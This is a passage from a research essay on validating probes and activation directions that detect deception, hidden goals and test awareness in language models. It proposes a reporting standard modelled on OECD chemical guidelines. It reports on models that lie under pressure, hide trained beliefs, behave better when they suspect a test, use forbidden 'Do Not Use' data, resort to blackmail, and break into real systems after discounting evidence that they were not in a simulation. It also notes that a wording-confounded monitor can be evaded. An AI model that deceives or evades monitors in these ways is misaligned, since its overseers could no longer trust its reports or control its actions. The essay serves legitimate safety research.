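Zhang and colleagues didn't have the agents' own activations, so they replayed the transcripts through another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and probed its activations. Their result shows that a model reading the transcript represents something that predicts a false report, but it can't show what the agent represented when it wrote the report.

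Most of these tests apply probes to data unlike their training examples, which is a stricter check than shuffling labels. They support claims that particular probes detect particular kinds of deception at measured rates. Those claims don't require interventions, because a monitor can work even if the model doesn't use the direction. Without interventions, though, the tests don't support claims to have found the mechanism of lying.

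### Few examples and uncertain labels

Natural examples of deception are hard to collect, even when models are under pressure. Zhang and colleagues' judge found deception in 114 of 459 runs by Gemini 3.1 Pro, 7 of 405 by GPT-6 Astra and none of 472 by Claude Opus 5. A researcher needs about 475 deceptive runs to measure a detection rate of 95% with a standard error of one percentage point. At GPT-6 Astra's rate, finding that many would require judging more than 27,000 runs.

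Researchers therefore usually produce deception by instructing, training or pressuring a model, which makes the label less certain. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, are concerned with strategic deception, in which a system tries to create a false belief to achieve some outcome. They describe three ways an example can fail to qualify:

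- The behaviour may be a reflex. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may have no aim of making Alice believe anything, just as an opossum plays dead by instinct.
- The model may be playing a role, so that it is unclear whether it intends to deceive anyone.
- The prompt may have changed what the model treats as true, in which case its false statement is sincere.

A useful way to test for a hidden belief is to give the model a task that doesn't mention it. Cooney and colleagues trained a model to believe that the user is female and to deny knowing the user's gender. When they asked it to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, it used the feminine form *allée*. Across such tasks, versions built on Qwen 3.5 27B acted on the trained gender in 60% of cases, and versions built on Qwen 3.6 27B in 78%.

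This kind of verification admits only lies that researchers can already detect in some other way, so the test set may leave out the hardest ones. Cooney and colleagues also kept only lies where the model's written reasoning showed its hidden belief. This favoured a judge that read the reasoning. That judge did best on the trained models, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82.

Labels can also be wrong because a data set marks the wrong answers as correct. Cooney and colleagues used a model to check the answers marked as correct in an existing data set of lies told under pressure. The model disagreed with the marked answer in 34% of examples labelled as lies and 13% of those labelled as honest. If each disagreement meant a wrong label, a perfect lie detector would have a measured balanced accuracy of only (0.66 + 0.87)/2, or about 0.77. This is a rough estimate, because the checking model also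 makes mistakes.

Using models as judges makes labelling cheap, but it can build shared errors into the data. In Zhang and colleagues' study, Gemini 3.8 Flash judged the runs, wrote synthetic training examples and was one of the models under test. In the clarification study, the judges' agreement was 0.53 on the kind of unsteered prompt used for the probe and 0.89 on the steered versions, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The judges also saw a note on what each prompt was meant to test. When they relabelled a sample of the study's responses, they matched their original labels 96.3% of the time with the note and 86.6% without it.

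### Directions for recognising a test

Evaluation awareness means internal or written signs that a model is treating its situation as a test. It casts doubt on every result in this field, because a model that behaves well only when it detects a test would look safe. In the system card for Claude Haiku 4.5, quoted by Willison, Anthropic declined to report full results for a set of extreme scenarios because the model had often written that it was being tested.

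Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) describes an attempt to suppress this awareness inside the model. According to *Tim Hua's Shortform*, the researchers obtained directions from sparse-autoencoder features and from pairs of contrasting prompts, such as one calling a scenario fictional and one calling it real. Steering against these directions made the model mention tests less often and sometimes increased its misaligned responses.

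In one scenario, the model was competing to train the most accurate content filter and had access to user data marked "Do Not Use". Normally it refused to use the data. When the researchers inhibited a feature labelled "fake or suspicious content", it used the data and acknowledged that this broke the rules.

*Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a review published on the forum LessWrong, reports that subtracting an evaluation-awareness vector raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's misalignment score from 0% to 8%. According to the system card, no intervention made Sonnet 4.5 behave worse than the earlier models Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4.1.

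To judge how much of an 8-point increase is due to evaluation awareness, a researcher needs to know what effect steering along other directions has. Anthropic compared its interventions with control settings, but a later replication on the open-weight model GLM-5 raised doubts about such controls. The news site gentic.news reports that directions for unrelated subjects also changed how often GLM-5 resorted to blackmail, so they weren't a neutral baseline. A researcher should therefore steer along many unrelated directions at the same strength and rank the evaluation-awareness direction's effect among theirs.

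Anthropic also tested whether the features predict behaviour without steering, using an earlier version of the model. The researchers sampled ten responses to each of 100 prompts that offered a chance to misbehave. Among responses that didn't mention a test, the features predicted misaligned behaviour only slightly better than chance. They explained a small part of the variation, so steering may exaggerate how much they normally affect behaviour.

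The feature's label is also uncertain. A feature for "fake or suspicious content" might help a model recognise fraud as well as artificial tests, and suppressing it could then make the model less cautious about real wrongdoing. Anthropic offers another innocent explanation, that recognising a test may simply make the model more likely to apply its ethical principles. Testing the direction on real fraud and on harmless but obviously artificial prompts would help distinguish these possibilities.

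The card supports the claims that inhibiting these features makes Sonnet 4.5 behave worse in tests and that the features probably have some influence without steering. It doesn't show how often the model would misbehave in real use. The effect may not carry over to other models. *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* (2025) steered several open models towards and away from test awareness, and the effect on safety behaviour varied by model.

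Yalvaçer reports in *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* that Anthropic continued this work in its 2026 card for Claude Mythos. Researchers again looked for unspoken awareness in the model's activations and examined what happened when they suppressed it.

A model can also mistake a real situation for a test. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of incidents in which Claude models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, and they discounted evidence that their surroundings were real.

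### The cost of each error

A false reassurance can lead a developer to release a deceptive model or give it more access. How much a clean result should reassure us depends on the detection rate. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model has a hidden goal, and the probe's false-alarm rate is 2%. If the probe raises no alarm, the remaining chance is:

| Detection rate | Chance of a hidden goal after a clean result |
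|---|---|
| 94% | 1.5% |
| 32% | 15% |
| 2% | 20% |

The first and last rows both use detection rates for the model with the hidden cloud-provider goal, so the same probe could be very reassuring or worthless depending on which persona was active. A detection rate of 32% with 2% false alarms gives a balanced accuracy of 0.65, the median for Cooney and colleagues' "did you lie?" probe on trained models. Asking more questions helps less than you might expect, because a probe that misses one lie will probably miss similar ones.

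A probe may also find nothing because it is the wrong kind of probe, even if the model has the information. In *Before the Choice*, Sion (2026) looked for information about options a model had not chosen. A preregistered probe identified the correct option in both members of a pair only 2% of the time, compared with 19.5% for a baseline that used the text and the model's choice. Sion concludes that this result limits what can be claimed for that probe but doesn't show that the model lacks the information.

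Wrongly flagging a model as deceptive can lead a developer to withdraw or retrain an honest model, and staff who see frequent false alarms learn to ignore real ones. Suppose a monitor checks a million replies, of which 100 are deceptive. With a detection rate of 94% and a false-alarm rate of 2%, it catches 94 of the deceptive replies but also flags about 20,000 honest ones, so only about one flag in 214 is correct. This is tolerable if a flag prompts a second, more resource-intensive check, but not if it automatically shuts the model down.

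Cooney and colleagues distinguish a weak hope for lie detectors, that they will be useful alongside other auditing tools, from a strong hope that they will support confident claims about what a model believes. They consider the weak hope plausible and the strong one out of reach for current methods. An auditor who uses a probe to choose which transcripts to read can tolerate many false alarms and missed lies. If a developer argues that a model has no hidden goal because a probe flagged nothing, the probe needs a high detection rate on lies the model was not instructed to tell, in the situations where the model will be used.

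## What to report for each strength of claim

Studies of concept directions usually include only some of the available checks, so readers have to work out what the evidence supports. Under the standard proposed below, authors would do this instead. No journal, regulator or AI developer has adopted the standard, and other researchers might reasonably choose different requirements.

### Five claims

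| Claim | Required evidence | Result that defeats it | Permitted wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association: the labels are related to the activations | A permutation test that shuffles labels in the units in which the study assigned them and reruns every step that used them | p above the level chosen in advance | "The labels and activations are associated in this data set" |
| Decodability: a probe predicts the concept on new data | Double cross-validation with related examples in one fold, and one test on examples from another source | The confidence interval for either score includes chance | "A linear probe predicts the concept for inputs of these kinds" |
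| Training: training put the concept there | The same analysis on at least 20 networks with random weights and on the input's word counts, with settings tuned separately for each | Random networks or word counts do about as well | "Training made the concept easier to read" |
| Identity: the direction tracks this concept and not a confound | Rival names written down in advance, and examples on which the names predict different scores | The scores follow a rival name | "The direction tracks the concept rather than the rivals tested" |
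| Use: the model uses the direction | Patching with scores from real inputs, and ablation, compared with control directions that change the activations equally | The controls do as much, or patching the direction does more than replacing the whole activation | "The model uses this direction at this layer for this task" |

The researcher runs the tests in the order listed in the table and makes no further claims about the concept after the first failure. This procedure needs no correction for multiple testing because the order is fixed, as it is when PLS components are tested in sequence.

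Listing the effect of training before use is a convention. A model can use information that any network would pass on, such as the presence of a particular word, so evidence of use doesn't depend on an effect of training. A researcher who isn't interested in training can leave out that row, but has to decide this before seeing the results. Identity is harder to leave out, because without it an intervention can show that the model uses a direction, but not that the direction represents deception.

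The last column is there because a statistically sound result can still be reported as a claim it doesn't support. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists four ways for an explanation to fail, and one is a mismatch between the quantity measured and the claim made, as when a researcher reports decodability as evidence that the network computes the concept. The researcher would need to make a weaker claim, since more data would not fix the mismatch.

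### What to publish whatever the claim

- **n, d and the effective dimension.** n should include the number of independent units, such as templates or topics. The effective dimension needs no labels, so researchers can estimate it from many more inputs than they have labelled.
- **Every setting tried**, including layers, token positions, penalties, estimators and any analysis the researchers abandoned.
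- **The fold structure**, with the examples that had to stay together.
- **The number of components and the rule that chose it.**
- **The whole null distribution.** Its centre can expose an error that the p-value hides. If prompts from one template land in both the training and test sets, for example, shuffling labels between templates gives a null centred well above chance.
- **Stability across resamples**, next to the stability of directions fitted to shuffled labels.
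- **Intervention controls**, with the size of the change that each one made to the activations, or a statement that the study made no interventions.
- **Code**, with the labels, the random seeds and, where possible, the activations.

### An invented study

Suppose researchers want to know whether a 32-layer language model represents the harmfulness of a request. They write 60 templates, half harmful and half harmless, and fill in each one five times. The numbers below are made up but consistent with the formulas for chance fit and sampling error.

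| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Examples | n = 300 prompts from 60 templates |
| Dimensions | d = 4,096; effective dimension 45, estimated from 20,000 unlabelled prompts |
| Settings tried | 32 layers × 2 token positions × 1 to 3 PLS components = 192 |
| Folds | 5 outer and 4 inner, with each template kept whole |
| Components | 1, by the one-standard-error rule, which chose 1 in four outer folds and 2 in the fifth |
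| Outer-loop AUROC | 0.88 (95% interval 0.80 to 0.94) |
| Null distribution | 999 shuffles between templates: mean 0.49, standard deviation 0.07, 95th percentile 0.61, maximum 0.71 |
| Stability | Directions from two halves of the templates: cosine 0.58, score correlation 0.84. With shuffled labels: typically 0.15 and 0.35 |
| Intervention controls | 199 directions fitted to shuffled labels, with changes of matched size |
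| Code | Released with prompts, labels, seeds and activations |

The number of templates matters as much as the number of prompts. If each template has k prompts with the same label, and templates account for a share s of the variance in the activations, chance fit behaves as though there were only n/(1 + (k − 1)s) independent prompts. With k = 5 and s = ½, the 300 prompts count as 100. One PLS component fitted to random labels would then have an in-sample correlation of about

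1 / √(1 + 100/45) = 0.56

Treating all 300 prompts as independent would give a baseline of 0.36, and a researcher who used it would mistake chance fit for a discovery.

The study passes the test of association because no shuffle reached 0.88, which gives p = 1/1,000. It also passes the test of decodability, with an AUROC of 0.84 (interval 0.76 to 0.92) on 100 prompts by other writers.

To test the claim about training, the researchers repeat the analysis on 99 networks with random weights, choosing the layer again for each network. These average 0.62 and none exceeds 0.70, so p is 0.01. Word counts reach 0.69, which is lower than the trained network's score, because "poison" and "explosive" are unrelated columns in a table of word counts, whereas the network has learned that the words have something in common. The model's own embeddings reach 0.77, and the interval for the later layers' advantage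 over them is 0.03 to 0.19. If the embeddings had done as well as the later layers, the researchers could have claimed only that training made the concept readable in the embeddings.

The study fails the identity test, which checks whether the direction tracks harmfulness or something correlated with it. Before running anything, the researchers had written down "alarming wording" as a rival name, because nine in ten of their harmful prompts contained an alarming word and only one in ten of the harmless ones did. They now write 60 harmless requests with alarming words, such as "How do I kill a frozen program?", and 60 harmful requests in mild language. The AUROC for ranking harmful requests above harmless ones should be near 1 for a harmfulness direction and near 0 for a wording direction. It is 0.31, with an interval from 0.22 to 0.40. Testing on prompts by other writers had not revealed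 the problem because those writers also used alarming words for harmful requests.

The interventions still change how often the model refuses. Patching scores from harmful prompts into 50 harmless ones raises refusals from 3 to 21. Patching scores from harmless prompts into 50 harmful ones lowers refusals from 44 to 26, and ablating the direction lowers them to 30. None of the 199 control directions raises refusals of the harmless prompts above 5, while replacing the whole activation raises them to 39. The model therefore seems to use the direction to determine whether to refuse.

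The researchers can report that training made harmful requests easier to tell from harmless ones in prompts like theirs, and that refusals depend partly on the direction they found. They can't claim that the model uses a representation of harmfulness. They also haven't fully established that the direction represents alarming wording, because 0.31 is some way from 0 and the direction may mix wording with harm. The next step is to fit a new direction to prompts in which wording and harm are unrelated, and to test it on prompts the first study didn't use.

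### What the nulls cost

Each shuffle in this study reruns the whole double cross-validation, which takes 1,285 fits. Each of the 5 outer folds needs one fit for every combination of 64 layer and token position pairs and 4 inner folds, plus a final fit. The real labels and 999 shuffles together need about 1.3 million fits.

Lenartowicz and Plisiecki measured 28 seconds for a Q2 test with 1,000 shuffles on 500 words described by 800 numbers each, compared with half a second for their corrected t-test. Scaled up to the invented study, the Q2 test would take about 14 hours on the same hardware. That is a small burden compared with writing and labelling the prompts. It is also avoidable, because PLS uses the activations only through their dot products. The researchers can compute a 300-by-300 table of these once for each layer and token position and reuse it in every shuffle, which cuts the arithmetic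 more than tenfold. If they first fix the layer, token position and number of components on other data, they can run the exact permutation test without refitting.

The random networks add about as much computation as running 30,000 prompts. For very large models, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that several other nulls require at most one forward pass, and that bootstrapping reuses stored activations. Saving compute is a fair reason to use 20 random networks instead of 99, but not a good reason to omit them entirely.

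### When a strict test misses a real signal

Power is the probability that a test detects a relation of a given size. In the invented study, an AUROC must exceed 0.61 to be significant at the 5% level, and sampling error is about 0.07. The study would therefore detect a true AUROC of about 0.67 four times in five, but would usually miss one of 0.58. With 240 templates, it would detect a true AUROC of about 0.59 equally often. Adding prompts to the existing 60 templates would help much less.

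A researcher who finds no association should report the smallest effect that the study would probably have detected, for example, "We found no association, and would have detected an AUROC of 0.67 with 80% power." The researcher can't conclude from this result that the model does not represent harmfulness.

Switching to a more powerful test is usually better than loosening the threshold. Across 35 comparisons, Lenartowicz and Plisiecki's corrected t-test needed a median of 22% fewer examples than the permutation test of Q2 to reach the same detection rate. The choice of test also matters for probes other than PLS. They applied their exact test to a ridge probe on word vectors, after adding noise to the words' pleasantness ratings. With 200 words, it detected the relation in every sample, while the Q2 test detected it in 70%. With 40 words, the rates were 43% and 28%. Both tests had false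 positive rates near 5%. At 40 words, even the exact test missed the relation in most samples, and only more data would help.

Exploratory work, in which a researcher looks through many directions for hypotheses, shouldn't have to pass these tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts such work from its own framework. A paper reporting exploratory work should label it as such, and anyone who later tests one of the hypotheses needs new data.

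### What a monitor has to show

A monitor can work even if the model doesn't use the direction, so the standard doesn't require evidence of use or of an effect of training.

Chemical regulators settled a similar question in 2004, when the OECD's *Principles for the Validation, for Regulatory Purposes, of (Quantitative) Structure-Activity Relationship Models* set out what should accompany a model that predicts a chemical's properties from its structure. The last of the five principles is "a mechanistic interpretation, if possible", and according to the notes, a model without one may still be useful to regulators. The principles include no "if possible" for the "defined domain of applicability", meaning the kinds of chemical for which the model gives reliable predictions.

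A monitor likewise needs evidence under changed conditions. The developer should fix the alarm threshold on one data set, then report detections and false alarms separately for each condition in which the monitor will run, including new topics, the current version of the model, and misbehaviour that nobody instructed. An average over conditions could hide a failure like the one with free users, where a probe missed nearly all of a model's denials of its hidden goal.

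This requirement includes much of the test for identity. Suppose the researchers in the invented study use their direction as a monitor, with a threshold that flags 5% of harmless requests. It might catch 20 of the 50 harmful requests by other writers, but only 4 of the 60 in mild language. A confounded monitor works only while the confound holds, and people who want to evade this one can choose milder words.

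A monitor can also receive inputs unlike any in its tests. Regulators had found that a valid model can still give unacceptable predictions, so the OECD's *(Q)SAR Assessment Framework* (2023) assesses each prediction separately for correct input, fit within the model's domain, reliability and suitability for the purpose. A monitor could likewise report "not assessed" instead of "no alarm" when an activation lies far from those in its test data. The permitted wording for a monitor is a count, such as "caught 20 of 50 harmful requests in this condition, with false alarms on 5% of harmless ones", which does not show what the model believes.

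### How the proposal compares with existing standards

The OECD principles translate fairly directly:

| OECD principle | Counterpart for a concept direction |
|---|---|
| A defined endpoint | What the label means, and who or what assigned it |
| An unambiguous algorithm | The estimator, every setting and the code |
| A defined domain of applicability | The model version, layer, token position and kinds of prompt |
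| Measures of goodness-of-fit, robustness and predictivity | In-sample fit, cross-validated score and stability, score on an external set |
| A mechanistic interpretation, if possible | Interventions, for a claim of use |

According to the notes on the endpoint, different experimental protocols can determine the same endpoint, so a model's developers need to identify the protocol they used. This advice applies almost unchanged to deception. A direction fitted to lies that researchers instructed a model to tell has a different endpoint from one fitted to lies told under pressure, even if papers call both deception. The principles have no equivalent of the untrained network, because a chemist's measurements don't come from a trained system.

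The 2023 framework turns the principles into checklists. Assessors mark each element as fulfilled, not fulfilled, not documented or not applicable, and they reassess a model when its purpose changes. Reassessment would suit probes, since a probe good enough to choose transcripts for a human to read may be far too weak to clear a model for release. The framework gives no method for measuring performance on external data, because its expert group found no scientific consensus on one. The proposal here has no settled definition of an external set to use either, so authors should describe exactly how their external set differs from the training data.

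*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* offers the closest existing standard for neural networks. It recommends that authors specify what they are explaining and how they measure error, report the error that remains under the best available explanation, quantify uncertainty, test against explicit nulls and state the scope of the claim. It goes further than the proposal on one point, recommending that when several explanations fit the evidence equally well, authors report all of them. For a concept direction, this could mean publishing the directions from all the bootstrap samples. Because the paper covers many methods besides probes, it does not specify what evidence each statement about a direction requires, whereas the five claims do.

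Guidance in metabolomics mostly concerns complete reporting. The field's standards initiative published minimum guidelines for data analysis in 2007. The newest guideline, *A Reporting Guideline for Observational Studies in Metabolomic Epidemiology* (Kelly, Reinke and colleagues, 2026), has 31 items and subitems and explicitly leaves the conduct of studies to researchers. Researchers can comply with such guidelines even if their study is badly designed, as long as they describe the design fully. The publication list above has the same limit, so the proposal also names the results that defeat each claim.

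### Whether chemists follow their own advice

Most papers don't report the tests their claims need, at least in the areas that reviewers have examined. Lee, Liong and Jemain call the permutation test an essential step in PLS-DA, but of the 68 articles in their review, they could cite only four that used one and two that used bootstrapping. Only about 10% of the articles specified which of two versions of the PLS-DA algorithm was used. Some researchers may have run tests they didn't report, but readers can't take those into account.

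Gromski and colleagues attribute some of the misuse of PLS-DA to software packages that make it easy to run with default settings that may not suit the data. Defaults rarely include a significance test. Lenartowicz and Plisiecki report that the PLS regression in scikit-learn, a widely used machine-learning library, has no significance test. The maintainers of the PLS package for R warn that its jackknife test, which estimates uncertainty by leaving out parts of the data in turn, is biased.

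Published guidelines haven't been enough to fix poor reporting. Considine and Salek (2019), in *A Tool to Encourage Minimum Reporting Guideline Uptake for Data Analysis*, describe poor uptake of the 2007 metabolomics guidelines. Their earlier review found that about nine in ten studies from 2008 to 2014 didn't mention how much data was missing or what the researchers did about it. *Statistical reporting of metabolomics data* (2019) examined 44 studies that used a comparable measurement platform. Thirty-one presented results in non-numeric formats, and half reported fewer than a third of the quantities measured. Kelly and colleagues found similar gaps in 50 papers published from 2019 onwards, most of which did poorly on sharing data and code.

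Considine and Salek suggest that uptake was poor because most journals didn't require the guidelines, which never got beyond the "proposed" stage and may have been too long. They also cite the view that researchers turn to guidelines too late to fix what they missed. They propose putting a short questionnaire in the file where researchers write their analysis, so that the answers become part of the paper. The publication list for concept directions would work best in the same way, with researchers filling in the settings, folds and rival names before anyone looks at a result.

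Researchers can still treat a fixed list as a formality. If it asks only whether they ran a permutation test, researchers who shuffled the 300 prompts individually could truthfully answer yes, even though this would have shrunk the standard deviation of the null from 0.07 to about 0.03. If it asks for the number of independent units and the null distribution, anyone who checks the answers can see the mistake. However, expert reviewers don't always agree when they check papers against a list. In Kelly and colleagues' review of 50 papers, at least three reviewers rated each paper, and they sometimes disagreed on whether an item was well reported or even relevant. Journals that adopt such a list should therefore have a reviewer rerun at least one null from the published code.
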